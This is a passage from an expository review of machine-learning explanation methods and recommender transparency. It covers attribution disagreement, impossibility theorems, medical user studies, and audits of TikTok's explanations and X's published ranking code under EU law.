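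They then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of model and data. For a network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Agreement was worse for a network that classified news. For most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words had the same rank in both explanations. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the inputs were large patches, but two gradient methods had a correlation of only 0.001 on single pixels.

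Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement between explanations grows with the number of inputs. If so, explanations of a recommender should disagree a lot, since a history of 95 films has more inputs than a typical sentence in a news report.

Some of the disagreement on the defendants' data followed a pattern. Plain gradients agreed with a smoothed version of the same method, and integrated gradients agreed with gradients multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The toy recommender suggests that this happens because the methods measure different things. Its gradients of 1, 2 and 2 measure the effect of small changes to the current history, while integrated gradients divides the whole score into credits of 1, 1 and 1. Neither result is wrong, and running a third method would not show which one the engineer needs.

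Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people working in industry or academic research. In 86 percent of the responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either. LIME with equal weights, Shapley values and integrated gradients from an empty history all give A, B and C equal credit, which would mislead someone who wanted to know which film T needed to win. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may make a model easier to explain, but it also makes agreement less useful as a check, because the training produced it. People can also manipulate explanations, so an auditor should be cautious about relying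 on any that a platform supplies.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some mismatches between an attribution and a model's behaviour are unavoidable. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, an input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

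Suppose a recommender uses the number of hours someone has spent watching cookery videos. The user has watched for two hours, and the baseline is zero. Consider two possible models:

- The score of a new cookery video equals the number of hours.
- The score rises by 3 in the first hour and then falls by 1 for every further hour.

Both models give a score of 0 at the baseline and 2 for this user, so any complete method must give the hours a credit of 2 in both cases. But watching a little more would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second, and someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which would happen.

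Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any attribution and any behaviour near the user's input. A sufficiently flexible model can behave in the required way near that input, then do whatever is needed between there and the baseline to make the attribution come out at the required number. For someone who tries to tell two kinds of behaviour apart from the attribution alone, the result is

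specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Specificity is the chance of a right answer when the model behaves in one way, and sensitivity is the chance of a right answer when it behaves in the other. Each is calculated for the model that makes a right answer least likely. Tossing a coin gives a sum of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are continuous, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof could be extended to inputs with more than a few possible values. It also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the person is asking about, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough to take the shapes the proof requires, as ordinary neural networks are. The guarantee concerns the worst case, and the models companies train might behave better.

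The theorem doesn't directly cover the simplest recommenders, because a history of watched and unwatched films doesn't satisfy its assumption about inputs. It is more relevant to recommenders that use ratings, viewing times or prices. But a similar problem occurs with yes-or-no inputs. Suppose another recommender scores T as A + B + C. For a user who has watched all three films, Shapley values and integrated gradients, both calculated from an empty history, are 1 for each film, as in the toy recommender. If B is deleted, T still wins with 2 points in this recommender but loses with 1 point in the toy recommender.

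A theorem by You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, does apply to yes-or-no inputs. They use a list of credits to predict the model's output for every possible subset of the inputs, then add up the errors. In the toy recommender, credits of 1, 1 and 1 are off by one point for four of the eight histories, so the total error is 4, and no other set of three credits gives a smaller total. For formulas with longer products, You and colleagues show that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

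Assigning credit to groups of inputs avoids this problem. If A gets a credit of 1, and B and C together get a credit of 2 that counts only when both films are present, the total error is zero. You et al. prove that m groups are always enough for a formula with m terms. They use the idea to build networks that select groups of inputs, make a separate prediction from each group, and add up the predictions. A platform could apply the idea more simply by writing "because you watched both B and C", but it would first have to find the pair.

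### What the theorem leaves possible

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested explanation methods on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, presumably because the tests concerned small changes to an input and these methods describe how the model behaves close to that input. On images, every method was close to guessing.

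So the failure extends beyond contrived models. But attributions remain reliable for linear models, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. The theorem is also no argument against running the model repeatedly, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once someone has decided exactly what they want to know.

They calculate how many runs this takes when the output can't change faster than some known rate. Suppose the output changes by at most as much as the input, and an engineer wants to know whether raising one input by up to 5 percent can change the output by more than 1 percent. If n is the number of randomly chosen changes the engineer tries, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

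1 − (1 − 0.4)ⁿ

Five runs give a 92 percent chance, with no risk of a false alarm. The number of runs needed rises steeply when inputs can act together. For ten inputs at once, a chance above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs.

Yes-or-no histories make this easier, because each film is either there or not. Checking whether T depends on B takes one run, and checking each of 95 films separately takes 95 runs. Checking every pair takes another 4,465, and every set of three another 138,415. An engineer investigating one disputed recommendation could test all the pairs and perhaps the sets of three. For larger sets, an attribution is still useful for choosing which deletions to try first.

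## Babic's argument, and what explanations do to the people who rely on them

Running a recommender on altered histories can show whether an explanation is faithful, but not whether people who read it make better decisions. The best evidence on that comes from medicine, as does a well-known argument against requiring explanations. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, accept black boxes in much of medicine but advise regulators not to require explanations. They use "explainable AI" mainly to mean surrogate models, and they object much less to interpretable models.

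### The case against requiring explanations

Babic and colleagues' central objection is that a surrogate's reasons may have no causal connection to the black box's output. A doctor who reads them still doesn't know how the black box works but now has the impression of knowing, which they call "ersatz understanding". They make an exception for researchers, who can use rough approximations to form hypotheses and then test them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes how a closer look at a model that predicted deaths in intensive care showed that it treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. Its predictions could therefore go wrong if a hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits.

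They also expect similar inputs to get similar explanations. If changing a few pixels of a scan produces a very different explanation, a doctor will reasonably doubt the method. LIME-RS had a similar problem, since its minor reasons often changed between runs on the same user. But a sudden change can also come from the recommender itself. In the toy recommender, film B adds 2 points to T's score for someone who has watched C and nothing for someone who hasn't, so a faithful explanation has to change when C is removed from the history.

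They also dispute the idea that explanations make it easier to find out who or what caused a mistake. An investigator who relies on a surrogate may follow a reason that played no part in the decision. Modern systems also contain several components, each of which may be a black box, so the investigator has to combine several partial explanations.

Babic and colleagues add that explanations can do harm. People tend to turn scattered facts into a simple story, and a neat explanation can make them overconfident or too willing to defer to a machine. Requiring explanations could also reduce accuracy. If regulators approved only systems that a surrogate can approximate well, developers would have to avoid some complex models. Babic and colleagues expect little loss of accuracy for structured data such as a few medical records, as does Rudin, but they expect more for images and genetic sequences.

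Most of these arguments are based on how the methods work. The article is a short policy piece and reports no experiment on how doctors use explanations.

### What they want instead

Babic and colleagues want regulators to examine how a system performs when its intended users work with it. They recommend well-designed clinical trials, at least for some of the riskier devices. This would have been stricter than American practice at the time, when most AI devices had reached the market through a route that requires a maker to show substantial equivalence to an existing product, usually without a trial. Babic and colleagues compare AI to drugs, which many doctors prescribe without knowing the details of the trials, because they trust the approval process.

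They also suggest letting people request outputs for different inputs or with additional data. In their example, a doctor and prospective parents use a decision aid together when a baby may be born at the limits of viability, to see how various uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. They cite evidence that people are more willing to accept an algorithm's predictions when they can interact with it, but this helps only if the predictions are good.

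This suggestion is very close to a counterfactual explanation. Someone who deletes film B from a history and sees T disappear from the recommendations has learned something true about the recommender without using a surrogate. So the charge of ersatz understanding has little force against a counterfactual checked by running the model.

For some decisions, Babic and colleagues do want interpretable models. They imagine an AI that predicts kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They think patients should be able to know the rules in advance, and they would accept lower accuracy to make the procedure fair.

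Rudin would agree about the dialysis machines, but for a different reason. She wants interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, whereas Babic and colleagues treat the serious harm medical errors can cause as a reason to use the most accurate model available. One of their examples is a deep network that detects more than 15 kinds of irregular heartbeat. If the network is more accurate than an interpretable model, they think understanding it matters less. The disagreement is partly factual, because Rudin doubts that black boxes are more accurate as often as people assume.

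### "Bait and switch"

Two of the four authors, Babic and Cohen, later moved closer to Rudin's position. In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (2023), they argue that post-hoc explanations are offered as the real reasons for a decision but are not those reasons.

They invent a law school that admits students by test score and undergraduate grades. On data for 150 made-up applicants, a linear model makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary between acceptance and rejection. At a test score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires 3.4. An applicant with that score who relied on the explanation and aimed for a 3.0 would be rejected.

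LIME would fit a new line near each applicant, which should reduce this error. Babic and Cohen reply that the school would then be giving different applicants different rules, and call such explanations "insincere-by-design". They compare LIME to a court clerk who has to explain why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that the lack of a diploma was the reason.

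The comparison suits some methods better than others. The clerk only looks for a pattern in past decisions, which is how someone would arrive at the misleading rule about film D in the toy recommender. LIME changes the inputs and runs the model again, which is more like asking the judge what the decision would be if the same prisoner had a diploma. Giving two people different reasons isn't necessarily insincere either, because a model with a curved boundary responds differently to a higher test score at different points.

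Babic and Cohen also answer the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that a decision needs a legitimate justification, not necessarily the actual reason for it. A bank could cite an applicant's low income, for instance, without knowing whether its model relied on income. Babic and Cohen respond that an acceptable reason is little use for predicting what happens next unless it is also the real one. They give the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of cloud but says it was because of distance, the follower will misjudge what the leader does in the next cloud and may crash.

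They conclude that designers should use an interpretable model unless there is evidence that a black box would be more suitable. They reject a general ban on black boxes because it could hold back innovation, but would consider one where procedural fairness matters, as in allocating organs for transplant. This is close to the stricter of Rudin's two proposed rules for governments.

### The reply from Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring

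Hatherley and colleagues reply to the *Science* article that an explanation can help people without reproducing the model's reasoning. Their best argument is that people who can predict a model's outputs have a functional understanding of it. This argument still holds against the objections as long as someone has tested those predictions.

Understanding how a model makes predictions does not reveal what causes the outcomes it predicts. In *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 patients, trained a model to predict kidney disease and explained it with SHAP. Insulin prescriptions counted most, because diabetes leads to both insulin treatment and kidney disease. Smoking counted least, although it was one of the causes. The explanation described the patterns the model had learned, but a patient who stopped taking insulin to lower the predicted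 risk would probably get sicker. Carriero and colleagues point out that interpretable models have the same limitation, so Babic and Cohen's claim that such models guide action needs qualifying. It holds for the law school's formula, which shows applicants how to change the school's decision, but a formula that predicts kidney disease may not show patients how to avoid it.

Hatherley and colleagues also object to a double standard. Human experts give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgments, and these too can be biased or encourage overconfidence, yet people rely on them in medicine. Babic and Cohen answer that the law tolerates this in judges because people may not know their own motives, while the designer of an algorithm can choose one whose reasons are available. That is a good answer only where an interpretable model works well enough.

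Another argument for explanations is that they help doctors justify decisions they make with AI. Hatherley and colleagues would combine them with "institutional explanations" of how the developers designed the system and tried to avoid bias, and with information about its reliability and known weaknesses. Most of the justification then seems to come from the evidence of reliability, which Babic and colleagues want anyway. Hatherley and colleagues also concede in a footnote that insincere reasons can't reliably guide action. For example, a manager who rejects a proposal because he fears for his own role, but blames the budget, will reject it again when there is money.

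Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, has a stronger argument that evidence of reliability isn't always enough. Suppose an AI recommends a double mastectomy. The doctor and patient need to discuss why this is better than the alternatives, and an accuracy figure doesn't help them much. But Carriero and colleagues' simulation suggests that an explanation of the model may not tell them why the treatment works better either.

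Finally, Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. They cite a study in which radiologists who saw highlighted images were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. If this were generally true, it would answer much of the case against explanations.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

A large American experiment found no such benefit when the AI was badly wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Without AI, participants were right about 73 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate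 model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps showed which parts of the X-ray it had used.

The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. These models reduced participants' accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not help them recover it. Unfaithful explanations do not fully explain this result, because some participants still diagnosed pneumonia when the heat maps correctly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

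One possible reason, which Holm discusses, is that doctors have to guess which features of the highlighted area the model used, and they tend to assume it used the ones they would have noticed. Explanations of right and wrong answers can also look alike. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the same inputs may contribute most to both.

A newer study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), separates cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right on ten of them. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from the language model GPT-4V. The table shows the change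 in accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge it. Compared with the bare answer, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. They raised overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. If the effects in each case stayed the same for a less accurate AI, written explanations would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right less than about 58 percent of the time. Overall accuracy did not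 differ by a statistically significant amount between methods, but when the AI was wrong, people were significantly less accurate with written explanations than with the bare answer.

Studies that test only correct advice can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the AI's advice was correct in every case, so participants could improve simply by agreeing with it.

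In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI answers hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, perhaps because they had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5 percent of the time. But medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more, which suggests that expertise offers some protection. Written explanations made the doctors' confidence match their accuracy more closely, but the doctors were no more accurate than with the AI's answer alone.

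One safeguard Hatherley and colleagues propose is to make people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. In the two experiments, showing the AI's answer first tended to increase the share of people who were right only when the AI was right, by 19 percentage points among doctors with written explanations. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group, so the results only partly support the safeguard. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

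Explanations sometimes have little effect either way. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI predictions. Adding highlighted images raised it to 88.5 percent, but this second increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias.

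These experiments support Babic and colleagues' warning about overconfidence, particularly for people without expertise. They also support testing systems with real users. In a randomized study summarized by Nature Asia (2026), members of the public who used language models for medical advice often gave the models incomplete information, and existing benchmarks had not predicted the problems that arose. Hatherley and colleagues are right that explanations can improve decisions under some conditions, but a platform or hospital would have to show that its own explanations do so.

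### Persuasion and better choices in recommenders

Recommender studies have mostly asked how people feel about an explanation, not whether it helped them choose well or reject poor recommendations.

*From latent factors to language* (2025) comes closer to separating persuasion from preference. Its explanations did not significantly change how much participants said they liked the recommended film, but participants who got explanations generally said they were more inclined to follow the recommendation. If both results are right, explanations can make people more willing to watch a film without making it seem better suited to them. The evidence on willingness is weak, though, because it consists of self-reports from only the participants who saw an explanation.

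*Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025) tested whether people want to hear a film's faults. Its 129 participants rated purely positive explanations higher than balanced ones for trust, transparency, effectiveness and satisfaction. All the explanations described features of popular films and none used personal data, so leaving out the faults can't have revealed more about how a recommender works. According to the paper, participants' familiarity with the films and the position of the negative comments may have affected the results. A platform that used ratings like these to choose its explanations would end up omitting information that might help someone avoid a bad film.

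More revealing explanations can also reduce trust. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025) describes a study of 341 people using a fitness recommender. They trusted its recommendations less when the explanations revealed that it relied on their friends' activities, and they had concerns about privacy. Lower trust may have been a sensible response, but a company trying to maximize trust would count it as a failure.

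Persuasion need not work against users. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that explanations using established persuasion techniques change what people select, especially when the item already suits their preferences. Explanations that worked only for suitable items would improve choices, but if the effect is merely weaker for unsuitable items, people will still select some of them.

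Researchers could test this by adapting the dermatology experiment. They would show people some films they were likely to enjoy and some they weren't, with and without explanations, then record which films people chose and whether they enjoyed them. If explanations increased people's chances of choosing either kind of film equally, they would be persuading people without informing them. This matters more for recommenders than for a diagnostic AI that is right five times in six, because a large share of recommendations may be items the user doesn't want.

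### How far the medical argument carries over

Babic and colleagues aimed their argument at health care but thought it might apply to other fields with similar features. Recommenders share several of these features. Their inputs can cover millions of items, and the people who read their explanations range from engineers to users with no technical knowledge. Many also chain several models, so one recommendation can need several partial explanations. But a bad film recommendation does far less harm than a missed cancer, and there is little reason to worry about losing accuracy where an interpretable model such as EASE performs as well as a deep one.

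Trials should be easier for a platform than for a hospital, because a platform can assign users at random to two versions of its recommender and compare the results within weeks. Yandex's live test, which counted active users, was this kind of experiment. The difficulty is deciding what counts as success. Doctors and patients broadly agree that a cancer test should find cancer, but more active users could mean that people like the music better or that they find the app harder to put down. Users, advertisers and regulators may disagree about which result a platform should want.

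Babic and Cohen's law school example has the same difficulty. They admit that it isn't clear what makes an applicant "admissible", so they assume that the school wants to predict law-school grades. Neither an explanation of the model nor a trial of its accuracy could show whether the school should aim to predict grades. Someone has to choose the outcome first, and on most platforms the company both chooses it and runs the trial. Some outcomes, such as a news feed's effect on a country's politics, are also hard to measure by comparing individual users.

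The suggestion to let people vary the inputs applies better to recommenders. If a platform's recommender uses the viewing history directly, the platform could let users exclude a film and immediately see the new recommendations. Users who excluded one film at a time might still miss the effects of combinations of films.

Babic and colleagues' case for using interpretable models where people compete for scarce goods can apply to recommender systems. Recommending a film to one viewer doesn't take it away from another, but musicians, sellers and employers compete for the few places near the top of a screen, and a model that determines who sees a job advertisement also affects who can apply. By this reasoning, a platform might keep a deep model for choosing films but use an interpretable one for job advertisements, even if the interpretable model predicted clicks less accurately.

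## Judging the explanations that platforms give

Outsiders can rarely run a platform's recommender on altered user histories, which rules out most tests of faithfulness. But a platform's explanation often includes a claim about the user, such as "you liked similar videos", and anyone who knows what the user did can check that claim. Researchers can be sure what a user did if the user is a sock puppet, an automated account that they control. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) lists five ways to audit an algorithm, including using sock puppets and reading the platform's code.

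### Comparing TikTok's reasons with what an account did

According to Social Media Today, TikTok users can tap "Why this video?" in a video's Share menu to see a couple of reasons for the recommendation, with a note that the reasons "may include" these.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used sock puppet accounts to check the reasons TikTok gives for recommending videos. Some accounts liked videos, shared them or followed creators, while others did none of these. The researchers saved the recommended videos and the reasons given, then compared the reasons with public data about each video and with the account's behaviour.

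Some reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. Many others didn't match the account's activity. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it recommended to one account that had never commented on anything.

The account had made no comments, so a comment of its own can't have led to the recommendation, however the recommender works. The words "may include" are a weak defense for TikTok, because they leave it uncertain whether a reason mattered but still imply that the user commented.

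The audit can't show where the mistake came from. The feature that writes the reasons may be unreliable, or it may poorly describe something the model did use, such as a prediction that the user would comment. TikTok's records may also have wrongly listed comments for this account, in which case the explanation could be faithful to a recommender that used incorrect data.

This kind of check also cannot show that an explanation is faithful. In the toy recommender, "because you watched A" would pass because the user did watch film A, even though the system would have recommended film T without that viewing. Similarly, a video may be popular in the user's country without that affecting the recommendation. The 34 percent figure comes from a single account and covers only one false reason, so it is not an overall error rate for TikTok's explanations.

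A true statement about a user's history may often be the wrong explanation for a TikTok recommendation. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work which found that only about 30 to 50 percent of recommended videos reflected the user's interests and actions. The real reason for many of the others might be that TikTok was trying something new. That earlier work, *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), suggests writing more detailed explanations using its measure of how recommended videos relate to a user's past activity. These would probably be better than TikTok's, but they would still describe a pattern seen from outside the model, which Rudin calls a summary of predictions.

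Users who remember what they did can catch a false claim about their own comments, but they can't check the rest of an explanation this way. Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the “Why”*, showed 120 people example explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations higher, and this knowledge affected ratings more than the platform or the style of explanation did. Participants were generally satisfied, but many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. That seems a reasonable reaction to a clear sentence that nobody can verify, though Alam and colleagues call it paradoxical. They conclude that users need to understand algorithms better. That might help people interpret an accurate explanation, but it wouldn't enable them to detect a false one.

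### Testing TikTok's "Not interested" button

Platforms also make claims through their controls. A button marked "Not interested" implies that pressing it will make the platform recommend fewer videos of that kind, and outsiders can test this by experiment.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to give several TikTok accounts the same history. They recorded the data that the app sends to TikTok as an account watches or skips videos, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and sent it again. In a check on cooking videos, the feeds of four accounts cloned this way were statistically indistinguishable from the original's and contained far more cooking than the feeds of new accounts.

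The researchers then made the clones behave differently and compared their feeds. On accounts that had shown an interest in cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the next 200 if the account kept watching them, 16 percent if it skipped them, and 4.75 percent if it marked them "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no personalization. So the button worked in this test, although users have to open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video to find it.

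The full experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each. In ten of the fifteen runs, "Not interested" reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did. After 200 videos, some accounts started watching the topic again while others kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the accounts that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic.

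| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A relapse doesn't necessarily mean that the button failed. Someone who starts watching cookery again may well want the recommender to suggest more of it. A relapse is more worrying for someone who is trying to give up betting and watches a few betting videos in a weak moment. The accounts were also much more persistent than most people would be, since they rejected every video they identified as on the topic and never developed a new interest. Kaplan and colleagues say that their results don't contradict users who find the button ineffective, because a statistically significant reduction may still be smaller than those users expected.

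Researchers could also use cloning to test explanations, though Kaplan and colleagues did not try this. If TikTok says it recommended a video because the user watched certain others, researchers could create two groups of clones, leave those videos out of one group's history, and see whether similar recommendations become rarer. This would be a deletion test that doesn't require access to the model. It would need many clones, because TikTok's feed is partly random. It also couldn't test the explanation "You commented on similar videos", because the method copies only watching and skipping in the main feed. Cloning also requires bypassing several of the app's security measures, so TikTok could block the method with an update.

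### How quickly audits go out of date

Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat earlier audits of what influences TikTok's feed. The work took about nine person-months, partly because the website had changed so much that they had to rewrite the software. They ran their accounts in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after one of the original studies. That study had found that following a creator had the strongest effect. In 2025, watching videos had the strongest effect, which grew if an account watched a video for longer or more than once.

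The evidence doesn't clearly show that TikTok had changed its recommender. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request the data TikTok held on their accounts, and found that TikTok may have disregarded likes and follows in some of the tests. Following also didn't seem to work on the website, even for accounts that weren't bots. Changing how they measured personalization could also produce completely different findings. Chance is a less likely cause, since repeating some of the tests soon afterwards gave much the same results.

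These problems affect some parts of the explanation audit more than others. If TikTok ignored a bot's likes, it may have been right to leave them out of the explanations it gave that bot. But the account that never commented had no comments for TikTok to ignore, so ignored activity can't account for the false explanations that account received.

The finding may be out of date. Mosnar and colleagues borrowed some of the explanation audit's measures but did not repeat its test of the explanations, and it seems no one else has either. TikTok may have corrected the feature since 2024, or its explanations may still cite comments that users never made. Checking would take only a few accounts that never comment and a record of the reasons they receive.

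### X's published code

X has taken a different approach by publishing code for its "For You" feed, which readers can inspect instead of trusting a sentence under each post. But a post's score is the usual weighted sum of predicted reactions, so readers also need the weights and the parameters of the model that predicts the reactions. X has published the weights but apparently not the parameters.

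The company first published ranking code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* notes that the release lacked key parameters and data, though an accompanying document suggested that a reply was worth 27 retweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warns that platforms change such weights often, and Twitter had already updated the file once by the time the article appeared.

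In January 2026, X released code for the new system, in which a transformer predicts 15 reactions to each post, from likes to reports of abuse. According to PPC Land, the release did not include the action weights, a trained model or any training data. In *xAI*, the engineer Ludovico Bessi (2026) called the code readable but not runnable. A second release on May 15 changed 187 files and included a version that people outside the company could run.

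The documentation for the May release of xAI's *x-algorithm* repeats a claim from January that the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". In machine learning, a feature is an input to the model, so this may be true of what the transformer receives. But the January code also applied rules that people had chosen, which lowered the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusted the scores of posts from accounts the user didn't follow.

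X added the action weights on August 13. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, and that the code also includes a bonus for new authors. He writes that the feed is no longer an almost complete black box.

That goes too far. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and copying a link has a weight of 40. If the model predicts a 10 percent chance that a user will like a post and a 0.1 percent chance that they will copy its link, the two reactions add

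1 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.001 = 0.10 + 0.04

to the score. The like contributes more, despite its much smaller weight, because it is so much more likely. Readers can't work out which reaction mattered most for a real post without the model's predictions, and the code alone doesn't show why the model predicted 10 percent for this user and 2 percent for someone else.

Readers can still learn from the code which reactions count against a post and which filters can remove it. They can also learn that the transformer scores each post separately, so a post's predicted reactions don't depend on the other candidates. These facts apply to every user's feed and would be hard for a platform to convey in a one-line explanation.

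Political bias is harder to find in the new code than in the old. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions directly showed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner. Now, he argues, any such preference is part of the trained model. The model learned from likes, replies and reposts, and he says that populist and right-wing accounts get a disproportionate share of these by provoking strong emotions. His account of how bias could arise without anyone programming it is plausible, but it can't be confirmed or ruled out from the code. He offered it as an expert comment on the code, not as a measurement of the feed.

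With the live model's parameters, researchers could run histories through the model and see how its predictions changed. Two anonymous guides list those parameters among the things X withheld: *cross-LLM analysis* (2026), which compiles three language models' readings of the May code, and *What's missing*, which covers the August release. Neither is a strong source, but they agree. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes an X executive who says that people can run the ranker themselves. If that ranker differs from the live model, though, their tests are faithful only to the model they have.

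Outsiders also have to trust that X runs the code it publishes. In July, Musk promised to publish the company's entire code after a security review and to invite third parties to check it against the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). An independent check would be more useful than another code release, especially if the reviewers could also test the live model.

X announced another tool in August, an "Under the Hood" page for people who have posted at least ten times in the past month. They can download a file that shows whether X has put any labels on their account or posts. This could be more useful than the code to someone who wants to know why few people see their posts, because it concerns their own account. But the file only covers labels, and few people may see an unlabeled post because its predictions were low.

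### What European law requires

European Union law doesn't require platforms to publish their code. The main rules on recommenders come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They ask for quite different things:

| Rule | What it requires | Must an explanation be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | A general description of the recommender's main parameters | Yes, but only in broad terms |
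| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation of certain automated decisions about a person | Yes |
| DSA, Article 38 | On the largest platforms, an option that doesn't use profiling | No, it gives users an alternative |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | On the largest platforms, assessment and reduction of serious risks | No, it concerns effects |

Article 27 requires platforms to state the main parameters in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The final law is more specific than the 2020 draft that Stray and colleagues criticized. Platforms have to list the most significant criteria for choosing content, explain why some matter more than others, and describe any options users have for changing them.

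The article requires some faithfulness, since a false list of criteria would not comply. But it calls for a global explanation, which a platform with a deep recommender can easily give without revealing much. For example, "We recommend posts based on your past activity" may be accurate for a transformer whose main input is the interaction history. The article also doesn't clearly require a reason for each video, so TikTok's false statements about comments could appear alongside terms and conditions that comply.

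The GDPR goes further for some decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). The court held that people in this position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not meet that standard. The court's standard is close to what Babic and Cohen want from explanations.

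The court also said that handing over a complex formula isn't enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Presumably, neither is publishing thousands of lines of code, as X did. The court suggested that a company might instead tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

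This right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and it is unclear whether a feed makes any. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, addressed this in September. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say it "cannot be excluded" that showing someone particular content is such a decision, notably where the consequences could be serious. Recommending films would probably not qualify, but deciding who sees a job advertisement might.

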